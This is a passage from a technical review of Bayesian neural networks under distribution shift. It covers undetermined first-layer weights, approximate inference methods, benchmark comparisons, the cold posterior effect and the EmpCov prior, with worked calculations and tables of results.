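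By Lemma 1, the combination of each hidden unit's weights along $c$ keeps its prior $\mathcal{N}(0,\alpha^2)$, and MAP sets it to zero. The BNN's average prediction therefore depends on how far a test input has moved off the subspace, while the MAP prediction does not. This proof relies on the rotational symmetry of the Gaussian prior, so it does not carry over directly to a Laplace prior, although Lemma 1 still holds there for dead pixels.

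Real data often satisfy such equations only approximately. Principal components are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the data vary along them. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, found that 86 of the 784 components account for 90% of the variance in MNIST, and 98 of 3,072 do so in CIFAR-10. The images hardly vary along most of the remaining directions.

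Linear regression gives a rough idea of how little variation is too little. Take $n$ examples that have variance $s^2$ along one principal component, and labels with noise variance $\sigma^2$. The posterior variance of the weight along that component is

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{1+n\alpha^2s^2/\sigma^2}$$

With 60,000 examples, $\alpha^2=1/100$ and $\sigma^2=1$, a component with a variance of 1 cuts the weight's variance by a factor of 601. The weight keeps half its prior variance if the component's variance is 1/600, and 99% if it is 1/60,000. This calculation is for linear regression, but it suggests that a neural network's weights can also stay close to the prior in directions where the data vary slightly.

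### Image patches in convolutional layers

A convolutional layer applies one small filter at every position in the image. Each weight in the filter is multiplied by pixels from all over the image, so a dead pixel in a corner leaves no weight undetermined. Proposition 3 shows that a similar problem can arise for patches. Applying a filter at every position is equivalent to applying a fully connected layer to every patch of the filter's size. If all the patches in the training images satisfy the same linear equation, the rotation argument applies to them, and one combination of the filter's weights keeps its prior distribution.

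For example, neighbouring pixels in most images have similar intensities, so fine checkerboard patterns are rare. If neighbouring pixels always matched exactly, the data would not determine how strongly a filter responds to a checkerboard. Random noise contains a little of every pattern, including checkerboards.

### Measurements on trained networks

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues tested the theory on networks trained on MNIST. They first projected the first-layer weights onto the principal components of the data, using whole images for the fully connected network and patches for the convolutional one. Along components with little or no variance, the BNN's weights followed the prior almost exactly, at several prior scales, while the MAP weights were close to zero. Drawn as an image, the MAP weights from all pixels to one hidden unit form a clear structure that fades towards the border,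 while those of a posterior sample look like noise.

They then added Gaussian noise to the test digits along either the 50 components with the lowest variance or the 50 with the highest. Noise in the low-variance directions hardly affected the MAP solution but made the BNN less accurate. The two were about equally robust to noise in the high-variance directions. This test gives stronger evidence than the first because it links the undetermined weights to lost accuracy. If BNNs were fragile for some general reason, they should also have done worse than MAP in the high-variance directions.

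### Why noise does more damage than translation

The theory implies that a corruption should hurt a BNN most when it moves images in directions that were nearly constant in the training data. Gaussian noise adds about the same variance in every direction, so it breaks every linear dependence. This agrees with the corrupted-image results, where noise was among the worst corruptions for the BNN in every architecture.

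Shifting a digit sideways or up and down moves the 5 × 5 patches in an image but hardly changes the set of patches, so their variance along each principal component stays almost the same. A convolutional BNN should therefore tolerate translation well, and it did. A fully connected network is more vulnerable, because a shifted digit can put ink on pixels that were always black in training.

Shift-MNIST also fits this account. The ten pixels that reveal the correct digit vary from one training image to the next, so the data determine their weights. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect a BNN to degrade more than MAP when this clue disappears, and the BNN was more accurate than MAP.

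### Small training sets

If the explanation is right, BNNs should also perform poorly with very small training sets, even without corruption. Fifty images can span at most 50 of the 784 directions in the space of MNIST images, which leaves at least 734 with no data. Ordinary test digits will differ from the training digits in some of those directions. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues trained the fully connected network on small samples and measured its accuracy in per cent.

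| Training images | MAP | BNN sampled with HMC |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 66.4 | 53.4 |
| 100 | 74.3 | 65.4 |
| 1,000 | 90.2 | 90.3 |

They suggest that the gap closes at 1,000 images because the training and test sets then have much the same low-variance directions. A border pixel that is black in all 1,000 training digits will be black in nearly all the test digits too, so its random weight rarely affects the predictions.

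This experiment is weaker evidence than the one with targeted noise, because a tiny dataset leaves the weights in every layer poorly determined, and the accuracies alone cannot show how much of the gap comes from the first layer. They do show that a BNN may not outperform MAP on ordinary test data when data are scarce, which is when people often recommend Bayesian methods.

### Dead neurons and nonlinear dependences

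The same argument can apply deeper in the network. A dead neuron is a hidden unit that outputs zero for every training image. In a posterior sample with a dead neuron, its outgoing weights have no effect on the training predictions, so they follow the prior, given the weights of the earlier layers. If a corrupted image activates the neuron, the neuron sends random signals to the next layer. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues think this could matter in very deep networks with many surplus weights, but they did not measure how often it happens.

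Linear dependences are important because fully connected and convolutional layers compute linear combinations of their inputs. An architecture that multiplies its inputs would be vulnerable to other patterns. Their example is a model inspired by a network unit for learning arithmetic:

$$f(x,w)=\prod_{j=1}^{m}(x^j)^{w_j}$$

Suppose that a certain product of powers of the inputs, $u=\prod_j (x^j)^{p_j}$, equals 1 in all the training data, where the exponents $p_j$ form a vector of length one. A change of coordinates separates out a factor $u^{\bar w}$, which is always 1 in training. Its exponent $\bar w$ therefore keeps its Gaussian prior. At test time, if $u$ is no longer 1, this factor has the average

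$$\mathrm{E}\big[u^{\bar w}\big]=\exp\!\big(\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2(\ln u)^2\big)$$

With $\alpha=1$ and $u=10$, the BNN multiplies its prediction by about 14 on average. MAP sets $\bar w$ to zero, which leaves the prediction unchanged. Such a dependence may be uncommon in real data, but it shows that the problem depends on how the data match the architecture and is not limited to linear equations.

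### How ordinary training avoids the problem

MAP's robustness depends on weight decay or small starting weights. A weight that never affects the training predictions gets no gradient from the training loss, so without weight decay it stays at its random starting value. Melamed and colleagues analyse this in two-layer ReLU networks where only the first layer is trained and the training data lie in a linear subspace. They prove that, with standard starting weights and no weight decay, a small change perpendicular to this subspace can flip an input's predicted label if there are enough perpendicular directions relative to the number of hidden units.

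Weight decay multiplies these unused weights by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. After $T$ steps, a fraction $(1-\eta\lambda)^T$ of the starting value remains. If $\eta\lambda$ is 0.0001, this is less than 1% after 50,000 steps.

Small starting weights help in the same way. In a three-layer network trained on simplified MNIST images, Melamed and colleagues found that smaller starting weights in the first layer made the network harder to fool with changes perpendicular to the data subspace, but had almost no effect on its robustness to changes within it. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues trained a fully connected network without weight decay and varied the range of its starting weights from ±0.001 to ±1. Smaller starting weights gave better accuracy on most corruptions. Ordinary training with standard starting weights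 remained competitive even without weight decay.

An ordinary network with large starting weights and no weight decay has the same weakness as a single posterior sample, because both have large random weights in the directions that the training data leave undetermined.

### Small perturbations that cancel in the average

A theorem in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022) seems to contradict Proposition 2. It applies to infinitely wide BNNs with independent Gaussian priors and training data in a linear subspace. The gradient of the output with respect to the input measures how fast the prediction changes as the image changes. Averaged over the posterior, this gradient has no component perpendicular to the subspace, so a tiny step off the subspace leaves the average prediction almost unchanged. Individual samples can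 still be very sensitive to such a step, but their changes cancel.

The proof uses the fact that an infinitely wide BNN is a GP. A function called the kernel, $K(x,x')$, specifies how strongly the GP's values at two inputs are correlated. For a fully connected network, it depends only on the products $x\cdot x$, $x\cdot x'$ and $x'\cdot x'$, and the average prediction at $x$ is a weighted sum of $K(x,x')$ over the training inputs $x'$. Let $v$ be a direction perpendicular to the data. The rate of change of the kernel as $x$ moves along $v$ is

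$$2(v\cdot x)\,D_1+(v\cdot x')\,D_2$$

where $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the kernel's derivatives with respect to $x\cdot x$ and $x\cdot x'$. The second term is zero because the training inputs lie in the subspace. The first is zero as long as $x$ lies there too. If $x$ has already moved a distance $c$ along $v$, then $v\cdot x=c$, and the first term no longer has to vanish.

The theorem and Proposition 2 are compatible because the theorem concerns steps that start on the subspace, while the damage comes from inputs far from it. In the ReLU example, likewise, an intensity of 0.3 hardly changes the average output, but an intensity of 3 raises it by 76%. Bortolussi and colleagues also tested BNNs of finite width on MNIST and on a similar set of clothing images. The BNNs were more robust than ordinary networks to adversarial attacks, which are small changes chosen to cause an error and which move an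 image much less than heavy noise does.

Neither result fully covers data that lie near a curved surface, as photographs may. Bortolussi and colleagues expect approximate cancellation there if the prediction depends mainly on nearby training examples, but they prove the theorem only for flat subspaces.

### Whether the extra variation is a fault

Random variation in a network can also improve robustness. In *Tackling covariate shift with node-based Bayesian neural networks*, Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2022) used networks that learn a single value for each weight but multiply the signals of the hidden units by random numbers. They compared two such networks on CIFAR-10, one of which started with twice the spread in its random numbers. That network gave the correct labels a higher likelihood on clean images and at every level of corruption.

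This noise is active during training, so the weights have to fit the labels despite it, and it acts like mild corruption of the training images. The random values of undetermined weights, by contrast, have no effect until the test image changes, so training does not prepare the network for them. However, the study measured likelihood in this comparison, and its networks are far from the exact posterior that HMC approaches.

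Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, consider almost the same situation. In their example, one input to a logistic regression hardly varies in training, so the data can barely separate its coefficient from the constant term. They argue that the model should become less certain when a test case has a new value for that input, so they let the prior depend on the test input as well as the training inputs.

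Slavutsky and Blei's aim is compatible with the explanation that the training data leave some weights undetermined. In a linear model, such weights already raise the uncertainty without changing the average score, though a fixed prior determines by how much. In a deep network, they also distort the signals that identify the object. Slavutsky and Blei avoid much of this difficulty by training most of the network in the ordinary way and treating only the last layer as random. They report better accuracy and calibration under shift than existing methods, but they use an approximate posterior and a new prior, so their results don't show how a BNN with an exact posterior and a standard prior would behave.

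### Losses that remain unexplained

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues attribute the collapse of the convolutional BNN on brightness and fog to the change in average intensity, which is 1.44 standard deviations for brightness and 0.89 for fog. If a corruption adds a constant $c$ to every pixel, a filter's output shifts everywhere by $c$ times the sum of its weights. A large negative shift can push the whole output below zero, and ReLU then erases the feature. Undetermined weights do not account for this collapse. A prior that shrinks the weights in low-variance directions helped this network under noise but not much under brightness or fog, which supports a separate cause.

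Blur is also puzzling because it was one of the worst corruptions for the ResNet-20, even though it removes fine detail and so should reduce the variation in fine patterns such as the checkerboard. Pixelation removes detail within each block but adds sharp edges between blocks, so it could increase or decrease variation along the undetermined directions. The paper's detailed analysis of corruptions compares noise with translation and does not settle either case.

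The results on photographs of house numbers are only partly as expected. The borders of these photographs need not be black, so a fully connected BNN trained on MNIST should lose accuracy on them. But it did about as well as MAP, while the convolutional BNN fell far behind. Perhaps the fully connected networks all did so badly that the BNN had little accuracy left to lose.

The sharpness of the loss surface may also contribute. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues suggest that low-density posterior samples lie in sharper regions, where a small change in the data raises the error more. When they plotted the surface for a ResNet-56 on noisy CIFAR-10 images, the loss rose less for the ordinarily trained solution than for randomly chosen weight settings. This comparison is only suggestive, because randomly chosen settings are not posterior samples.

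The direct measurements of undetermined weights come from small networks on MNIST, where exact linear dependences exist. For the ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, which first drew attention to the problem, the evidence for this explanation is a similar pattern of accuracy losses under noise. Nobody has reported how much accuracy that network would recover if its undetermined weights were set to zero.

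## Approximate inference and tempering under shift

Deep ensembles, dropout at test time and several Gaussian approximations often predict better on shifted data than accurate samples from the posterior. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues argue that these approximations are more robust because they keep weights small when the training data don't determine them.

### Approximations that stay near the MAP solution

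Each member of a deep ensemble is an approximate MAP solution. Weight decay has shrunk its undetermined weights almost to zero, so a pixel that was black throughout training has almost no effect on its predictions or on the ensemble's average. The members still respond differently to features that varied in training, so averaging can cancel some of their errors.

SWAG (stochastic weight averaging–Gaussian) continues ordinary training, saves the weights at intervals and fits a Gaussian to them. By then, weight decay has shrunk the weights that the training data don't determine, so SWAG's Gaussian is narrow in the directions where the exact posterior is widest.

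Dropout at test time also starts from a trained network close to MAP. Each random pass removes some hidden units but adds no random weights, so if every unit in the full network ignores a certain direction in the input, the remaining units ignore it too. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues argue these points about SWAG and dropout but did not run experiments to test them.

### Why independent weights can be safer

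Unlike these methods, variational inference approximates the posterior directly. It may still have the same problem, depending on the shape of the Gaussian.

Consider again two pixels that always have the same intensity in training, so that the data determine the sum of their weights but not the difference. For a calculation, take linear regression with 60,000 examples, a mean squared intensity of 1, a noise variance of 1 and a prior variance of 1/100 for each weight. The posterior is then Gaussian, and the inverse of its covariance matrix is

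$$P=\begin{pmatrix}60{,}100 & 60{,}000\\ 60{,}000 & 60{,}100\end{pmatrix}$$

The posterior variance is 1/120,100 along the direction in which both weights rise together and 1/100, the same as the prior's, along the direction in which one rises as the other falls.

MFVI treats the two weights as independent, so minimising $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ gives each weight the variance $1/P_{ii}=1/60{,}100$. MFVI has this same variance along the undetermined direction, where the exact posterior's variance is 601 times larger. With independent weights, MFVI cannot increase the variance of their difference without also increasing the variance of their sum, which would fit the data badly. If a corruption brightens only the second pixel by 1, the prediction's standard deviation across posterior samples is 0.07 under the exact posterior and 0.004 under MFVI.

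This protection is absent when a pixel is dead. The off-diagonal entries of $P$ for that pixel's weight are all zero, and its diagonal entry is just the prior's 100. MFVI therefore gives the weight its full prior variance, as exact inference does.

A Gaussian with an unrestricted covariance matrix would reproduce the posterior in this example exactly, including the wide direction. In a neural network with linearly dependent inputs and a Gaussian prior, the best-fitting Gaussian also reproduces the wide direction, because the undetermined combination of weights has an exactly Gaussian posterior and is independent of everything else. The more flexible approximation is therefore more fragile under shift.

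### MFVI on corrupted digits

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues tested MFVI on their fully connected network. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The network was trained on MNIST, and the first column is for clean digits, although they label it CIFAR-10.

| Test images | MAP | MFVI | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5 | 97.9 | 98.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6 | 62.5 | 43.2 |
| Motion blur | 86.7 | 82.2 | 82.1 |
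| Changed scale | 77.6 | 70.5 | 69.5 |
| Brightness | 50.6 | 68.9 | 22.3 |
| Stripe | 34.1 | 47.7 | 34.8 |
| Edges only | 68.0 | 70.0 | 63.3 |

Under Gaussian noise, the accuracy of MFVI falls between those of MAP and HMC. This fits the theory well, because MFVI also has the dead-pixel problem but avoids most of the effect of other linear dependences.

The other rows fit this explanation less well. On motion blur and changed scale, MFVI was about as inaccurate as HMC. On brightness, MFVI beat MAP by 18 points, even though brightening a digit switches on all the dead pixels, whose weights MFVI should leave as random as HMC does. Something besides undetermined weights must affect the brightness result. The optimiser may not reach the best-fitting Gaussian, but the experiment did not examine this.

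### Closeness to HMC and accuracy under corruption

If accurate inference causes the fragility, methods that predict more like HMC should be less accurate on corrupted images. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues measured each method's accuracy and its agreement with HMC, which is the percentage of images to which the method and HMC assign the same class, for the ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10-C. They also tried three refinements of SGLD: momentum, which carries over part of each previous step; a cyclical schedule, in which the steps repeatedly start large and shrink; and a preconditioner, which rescales the steps.

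| Method | Accuracy on corrupted images | Agreement with HMC |
|---|---|---|
| Single SGD network | 71.0 | 72.0 |
| MFVI | 75.4 | 75.5 |
| SGLD | 78.8 | 78.0 |
| SGLD with momentum | 78.2 | 79.0 |
| Deep ensemble | 77.0 | 79.3 |
| SGLD with all three refinements | 73.4 | 79.7 |
| SGLD with momentum and cyclical steps | 76.4 | 80.9 |

The two samplers with cyclical steps agreed with HMC more closely than plain SGLD did, but they were less accurate. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues conclude that a more faithful approximation can reduce robustness. They suggest that the gains of Bayesian methods on corrupted data may be a sign of poor approximation.

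The table supports only a weak version of this claim. The single SGD network agreed least with HMC and was also the least accurate method listed. The sampler closest to HMC was three points more accurate than the one with all three refinements. None of the methods came very close to the 86% agreement between one HMC chain and the other two on these images.

The argument about undetermined weights covers ensembles, SWAG, dropout and variational inference, but it does not explain why SGLD was the most robust method in the study. SGLD adds random noise at every step, and only this noise and the prior affect a weight that doesn't change the training predictions. A long enough run should therefore spread such a weight over its whole prior, as HMC does.

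### Evaluations on realistic shifts

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) was an early large-scale comparison of uncertainty estimates under shift, using image, text and categorical data. Deep ensembles performed best and variational inference worst, according to a later summary in *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023). This ranking became a common reason to prefer ensembles.

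Seligmann and colleagues wanted less artificial tests than corrupted copies of small photographs, so they used six datasets from WILDS, a collection in which the shift arises from how people gathered the data. In one, a network identifies 182 animal species in camera-trap photographs, and the test photographs come from cameras in new locations. In others, the test data are satellite images from different years, images of cells from new laboratory batches, or product reviews by new customers. The networks did not receive the location, date or other metadata.

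One study compared MAP with several approximations, including SWAG, dropout and variational methods, and with ensembles of these approximations, such as several SWAG models trained separately. A deep ensemble represents each region of high posterior density by a single point, and an ensemble of SWAG models adds some of the spread around each point.

On the three image classification tasks, ensembles were more accurate and better calibrated than single models by a wide margin, even though all members started from the same pre-trained network and at first differed only in their last layers. Replacing the members' point estimates with SWAG or dropout models brought only a small further gain. Variational methods were about as accurate as MAP on two of these tasks, but most were much less accurate on the cell images, which have 1,139 classes. On the task of estimating wealth from satellite images,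 accuracy varied too much between runs to tell the methods apart.

Seligmann and colleagues measured a signed calibration error, which is positive when a model is too cautious and negative when it is too confident. Ensembling almost always lowered confidence, which helped overconfident models but made some well-calibrated ones too cautious. Lower confidence under shift is therefore not by itself evidence that a model represents uncertainty better.

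They also found that much of the drop in accuracy on a seventh dataset, of tissue images, came from batch normalisation rather than the shift itself. A comparison of Bayesian methods on that dataset could easily have measured the effect of batch normalisation instead of how well the methods handle the shift.

### Fine-tuned language models

The usual ranking of methods changed on the two text tasks, in which DistilBERT, a small pre-trained language model, classified comments as toxic or not and predicted the star ratings of reviews. Ensembles were no more accurate than single models. The most accurate methods were two forms of variational inference, one of them a mean-field method applied only to the last layer.

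Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the ensemble members stayed too close together. All of them start from the same pre-trained weights, so fine-tuning may lead them to the same region of the posterior, and averaging nearly identical networks gives almost the same predictions as using one. The number of training steps does not seem to be the reason, because the toxic-comment task used 84,000 steps and the camera-trap task, where ensembles did help, used 97,000.

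They also checked two simpler explanations for the success of variational inference. Reducing weight decay made the MAP model more accurate on toxic comments, but it still did not match variational inference. Restricting SWAG and dropout to the last layer did not make them match it on the reviews. Another mean-field method with a different optimiser was much less accurate than the successful one, so the independence assumption alone does not explain the result. Both tasks used DistilBERT, and other language models may behave differently.

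Sommer and Rügamer's 2026 survey includes a much larger language model, but its reported gain was in detecting unfamiliar text, not in accuracy under shift.

### What benchmark results say about exact inference

A benchmark of this kind compares approximations with one another and with MAP. An approximation that does well is a good candidate for similar tasks, but its success is little evidence that the exact model average would do as well. On CIFAR-10-C, where HMC provides a reference, several approximations were more accurate than HMC. The WILDS tasks have no such reference.

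The text experiments are particularly far from testing exact inference over all the weights. Only the last layer is random, so the class scores are linear in the random weights, whereas the loss of accuracy from undetermined weights arises in models that are nonlinear in their random weights. A fully Bayesian DistilBERT could behave quite differently.

It is even hard to say which approximation is closest to the exact posterior. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues found that mean-field variational inference was further from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) than a deep ensemble was. Seligmann and colleagues used the same HMC samples and found that SWAG, dropout and a mean-field method with a better optimiser were all closer than a deep ensemble. They note that critics have questioned the samples because predictions from different chains agree too little. Farquhar argues that the architecture, the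 data and the optimiser interact in ways too complicated for anyone to tell in advance which of two methods is more principled. He proposes judging an approximation by how useful it is for particular decisions.

### Cold posteriors

Another way to depart from exact inference is to sharpen the posterior on purpose. A cold posterior is

$$p_T(w\mid\mathcal{D})\propto\big[p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)\,p(w)\big]^{1/T},\qquad T<1$$

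where $T$ is called the temperature. At $T=1$ this is the ordinary posterior. Setting $T=0.1$ has the same effect as including every training example ten times and dividing the variance of a Gaussian prior by ten. As $T$ approaches zero, all the probability collects at the MAP solution.

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues found in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020) that cooling the posterior greatly improved predictions on ordinary test data. They used the SGLD variant with all three refinements in the table above. A ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 became more accurate at temperatures below 1/10, and the benefit persisted down to 1/10,000. At $T=1$, averaging over posterior samples gave worse predictions than a single network trained with SGD. A network that classified film reviews did best at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2.

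They called this the cold posterior effect and saw it as a serious problem for the Bayesian approach, because sharpening the posterior deliberately overstates the evidence. They knew of no published BNN that performed well at $T=1$. Many earlier papers had used some form of tempering, in at least one case because of a programming mistake.

A poor sampler could produce such an effect. To test this, Wenzel and colleagues generated artificial data from a small network with weights drawn from the prior. $T=1$ must be best on average for such data. Both HMC and their own sampler performed best at $T=1$, which suggests that the sampler did not cause the effect. Changing the batch size on the real tasks did not remove the effect. These checks make a poor sampler a less likely cause but do not rule it out, because the artificial problem used networks with only ten units per layer.

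### Data augmentation and the cold posterior effect

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues dispute that BNNs need cooling. Their HMC samples at $T=1$ outperformed SGD and a deep ensemble on clean CIFAR-10 images. On the film reviews, they ran HMC at six temperatures from 0.03 to 10, and $T=1$ gave the best accuracy and likelihood. When they reran Wenzel and colleagues' code for this task with its default settings, they got 85.5% accuracy at $T=1$, well above the published 81%.

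For the images, they attribute the effect mainly to data augmentation. They ran Wenzel and colleagues' sampler on CIFAR-10 with and without augmentation, using two ways of normalising the signals in the network.

| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy at T = 1 | Accuracy at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.5 | 91.1 |
| Each image separately | Yes | 85.5 | 89.6 |
| Batch | No | 86.9 | 85.2 |
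| Each image separately | No | 84.3 | 80.8 |

Cooling the posterior raised accuracy by about four points with data augmentation and lowered it without augmentation. A plausible reason is that, with augmentation, the network trains on many versions of each image but the likelihood counts each image only once. The posterior is then wider than the available information justifies, and cooling narrows it.

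Wenzel and colleagues had already run the ResNet without augmentation or batch normalisation. They called the result slightly inconclusive but thought that the effect remained. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues read the same curves as showing nearly optimal performance at $T=1$. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), which reviews the later literature, notes that for some models the effect does not disappear completely even when the analysis accounts for augmentation.

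### Curated labels, poor priors and underfitting

Aitchison proposed that the cold posterior effect comes from how people curate benchmark datasets. Suppose three annotators label each image independently, and only images on which all three agree enter the dataset. If a network gives the correct label a probability $p$, the probability that all three annotators choose it is $p^3$. The usual likelihood contains only $p$, so it undercounts the evidence, and raising it to a higher power partly corrects this. According to *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022), curation explains only part of the effect.

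Wenzel and colleagues suspected that the prior caused the cold posterior effect. When they drew weights for the ResNet-20 from a standard Gaussian, a typical draw assigned nearly all the training images to the same few classes, which is a poor prior belief about photographs. The effect also grew stronger in larger networks. But changing the variance of the Gaussian did not remove it, so a badly chosen scale does not fully explain it. Heavy-tailed priors reduced the effect in experiments by Fortuin, Ober and colleagues. Priors that depend on the data seem to weaken it in smaller models and strengthen it in larger ones.

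More than one of these explanations may be true. Experiments in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the cold posterior effect with each of the three factors alone. So if a remedy works in one experiment, we can't conclude that the same cause is present in another.

The thesis *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) offers a more general explanation, arguing that a wrong prior or likelihood leads to a cold posterior effect only if the ordinary posterior underfits, meaning it fits the data less closely than it should. Cooling moves probability towards weight settings that fit the data better. This would explain why cooling helps with several different mistakes in the model.

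The thesis also argues that a cold posterior is a proper Bayesian posterior for a different model. For classification, a short calculation shows how this can work. Let $Z_i(w)$ be the sum of $p(y\mid x_i,w)^{1/T}$ over all classes $y$. Then

$$p(w)^{1/T}\prod_i p(y_i\mid x_i,w)^{1/T}=\Big[p(w)^{1/T}\prod_i Z_i(w)\Big]\prod_i\frac{p(y_i\mid x_i,w)^{1/T}}{Z_i(w)}$$

The fractions on the right are a valid likelihood because they sum to one over the classes. The bracket acts as a new prior that depends on the training images but not on their labels. Wenzel and colleagues had rejected an earlier claim by Wilson and Izmailov that a simple change of likelihood is enough. The difficulty is that $Z_i(w)$ varies with the weights, so it can't be dropped as a constant and instead becomes part of the prior. The equation doesn't establish whether this new prior expresses a reasonable belief.

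The effect also appears outside standard classification. *Priors Matter* (2025) tested Bayesian networks that learn to play simple video games by trial and error and found that they performed better at lower temperatures. The paper cites a proof that tempering does not affect predictions under certain conditions, including a large sample. These networks start with very little data, so the proof does not rule out a benefit.

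### Temperature on shifted data

Most of this debate concerns ordinary test data, but cooling also directly affects how the network behaves under shift. If an undetermined weight has a Gaussian prior with variance $\alpha^2$, cooling reduces its posterior variance from $\alpha^2$ to $T\alpha^2$. At $T=0.01$, the weight's random values are a tenth as large. In the earlier example with 100 dead pixels, a corruption of intensity 3 then has the same hardly noticeable effect on the hidden unit as one of intensity 0.3 had at $T=1$.

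Cooling should thus help most under noise, and experiments are consistent with this. When Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues sampled a fully connected MNIST network at $T=0.001$, it was about as robust to Gaussian noise as a network trained with SGD. They thought cooling would probably also make BNNs much more robust on CIFAR-10-C.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues tested this idea with $T=0.01$ and found a much smaller benefit. On MNIST, cooling helped with some kinds of noise but reduced accuracy on the brightness and stripe corruptions, and average accuracy across all corruptions hardly changed. On CIFAR-10-C, cooling again helped the small convolutional network under noise, but it improved overall accuracy only slightly and made the network considerably less accurate on clean photographs. Further trials on MNIST, with temperatures from 0.1 to 0.001 and two prior variances, gave similar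 results.

It is surprising that cooling hurts performance on brightness, because it moves the posterior towards the MAP solution, and MAP was far more accurate than HMC on bright digits in the fully connected network. Cooling evidently affects more than the undetermined weights, since it also narrows the distribution of every weight the data constrain and removes some of the variety that makes averaging useful.

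### Contraction onto a wrong model

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues cite work by Minka, Domingos and Masegosa on the opposite failure, in which the posterior contracts onto a poor solution because the model contains no good one. Minka stated the central point in the title of a 2000 paper, "Bayesian model averaging is not model combination".

A coin illustrates the problem. Suppose that a fair coin lands heads in 50 of 100 tosses, but the only two models available give heads a probability of 0.3 or 0.8. Both are wrong. If they start with equal prior probability, the posterior odds in favour of the first are

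$$\left(\frac{0.3\times0.7}{0.8\times0.2}\right)^{50}\approx 800{,}000$$

The model average therefore predicts heads with a probability of 0.3. An equal mixture of the two models would predict 0.55, which is much closer to the truth, but Bayes' rule weights each model by how well it fits the data on its own, so the single best model dominates. More tosses increase the weight on the model that predicts 0.3. A deep ensemble weights its members equally however much data arrives, so it keeps the benefit of combining them.

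The remedy here is to warm the posterior. At $T=10$ the odds fall to about 4 to 1, and the average prediction rises to 0.40. Grünwald and others developed SafeBayes, which Wenzel and colleagues describe as using temperatures above 1 to slow the contraction when the model is misspecified. Masegosa instead derived alternatives to the posterior that reward disagreement among the averaged networks. These provably predict better than the ordinary posterior when the model is misspecified. Wenzel and colleagues find this promising but do not think it fully explains cold posteriors.

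A misspecified network's posterior could be too narrow for some weights and too wide for others, which stay at their prior. No single temperature would then correct both problems, because cooling narrows the posterior for all the weights and warming widens it for all of them.

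## Priors designed to keep accuracy under shift

Unlike a temperature, a prior can be narrow for the combinations of weights that the training data do not determine and wide for the rest. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues designed two priors on this principle after finding that familiar alternatives to the Gaussian did not help enough.

### Changing the shape of the prior

Fortuin and colleagues had found that ordinary training often produces weights with heavier tails than a Gaussian, so a heavy-tailed prior was an obvious candidate. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues compared four families of priors on corrupted MNIST digits, with several settings for each. The Laplace and Student-t priors have heavier tails than a Gaussian. The exp-norm prior, with density proportional to $\exp(-\lVert w\rVert^p/2\alpha^2)$, is Gaussian at $p=2$ and has heavier tails for smaller $p$ and lighter tails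 for larger $p$.

| Prior | Networks tested | Accuracy compared with MAP |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Fully connected, convolutional | Lower on almost every corruption |
| Laplace | Fully connected, convolutional | Higher on stripe, otherwise much like the Gaussian under noise |
| Student-t | Fully connected | Equal or higher when the corruption shears, rotates, rescales or moves the digit |
| Exp-norm | Fully connected | Equal on one kind of noise and higher on stripe, but lower than the other priors on clean digits |

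All four did poorly under Gaussian noise, brightness and fog.

The dead-pixel example suggests why the prior's shape matters so little. In that example, a corruption adds three times the sum of 100 random weights to a hidden unit's input. The sum's variance depends only on the variance of each weight, and a sum of so many independent terms is close to Gaussian even if the individual terms are not. A Laplace prior with the same variance therefore leads to almost the same damage. A smaller variance for all the weights would reduce the damage but also restrict the weights used to recognise digits.

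*On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) gives a more general version of this result, using a local approximation of the posterior. With a Gaussian prior, the posterior keeps the prior's covariance in every direction of weight space where the likelihood is flat, so a remedy has to change the prior's covariance in those directions.

### The EmpCov prior

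EmpCov, short for empirical covariance, is a Gaussian prior for the first layer. Its variance in each direction follows the variance of the training inputs in that direction. To construct it, one subtracts the average input from every $x_i$ and computes the covariance matrix

$$\Sigma=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i x_i^\top$$

The weights $w$ from the inputs to one hidden unit then have the prior

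$$w\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\;\alpha\Sigma+\epsilon I)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the overall scale, and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number that keeps the variance above zero in every direction. The later layers use the usual independent Gaussian prior.

Suppose that the training inputs do not vary along some direction $p$ of length one, so that $x_i^\top p=c$ for every example. Then

$$\Sigma p=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i x_i\,(x_i^\top p)=\frac{c}{n-1}\sum_i x_i=0$$

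because the centred inputs sum to zero. The prior variance of the weights along $p$ is therefore $p^\top(\alpha\Sigma+\epsilon I)p=\epsilon$. Along a principal component where the inputs have variance $s^2$, it is $\alpha s^2+\epsilon$.

In the dead-pixel example, each of the 100 weights had a prior variance of 1/100. If $\epsilon=0.0001$, EmpCov reduces this by a factor of 100. A corruption of intensity 3 then adds a random term with variance

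$$100\times 3^2\times 0.0001=0.09$$

The standard deviation falls from 3 to 0.3, and the unit's average output falls from 1.76 to 1.00, the same as under MAP. The protection is weaker at intensity 10, where the standard deviation is 1 and the average output is 1.08, still much better than the 4.51 under the default prior.

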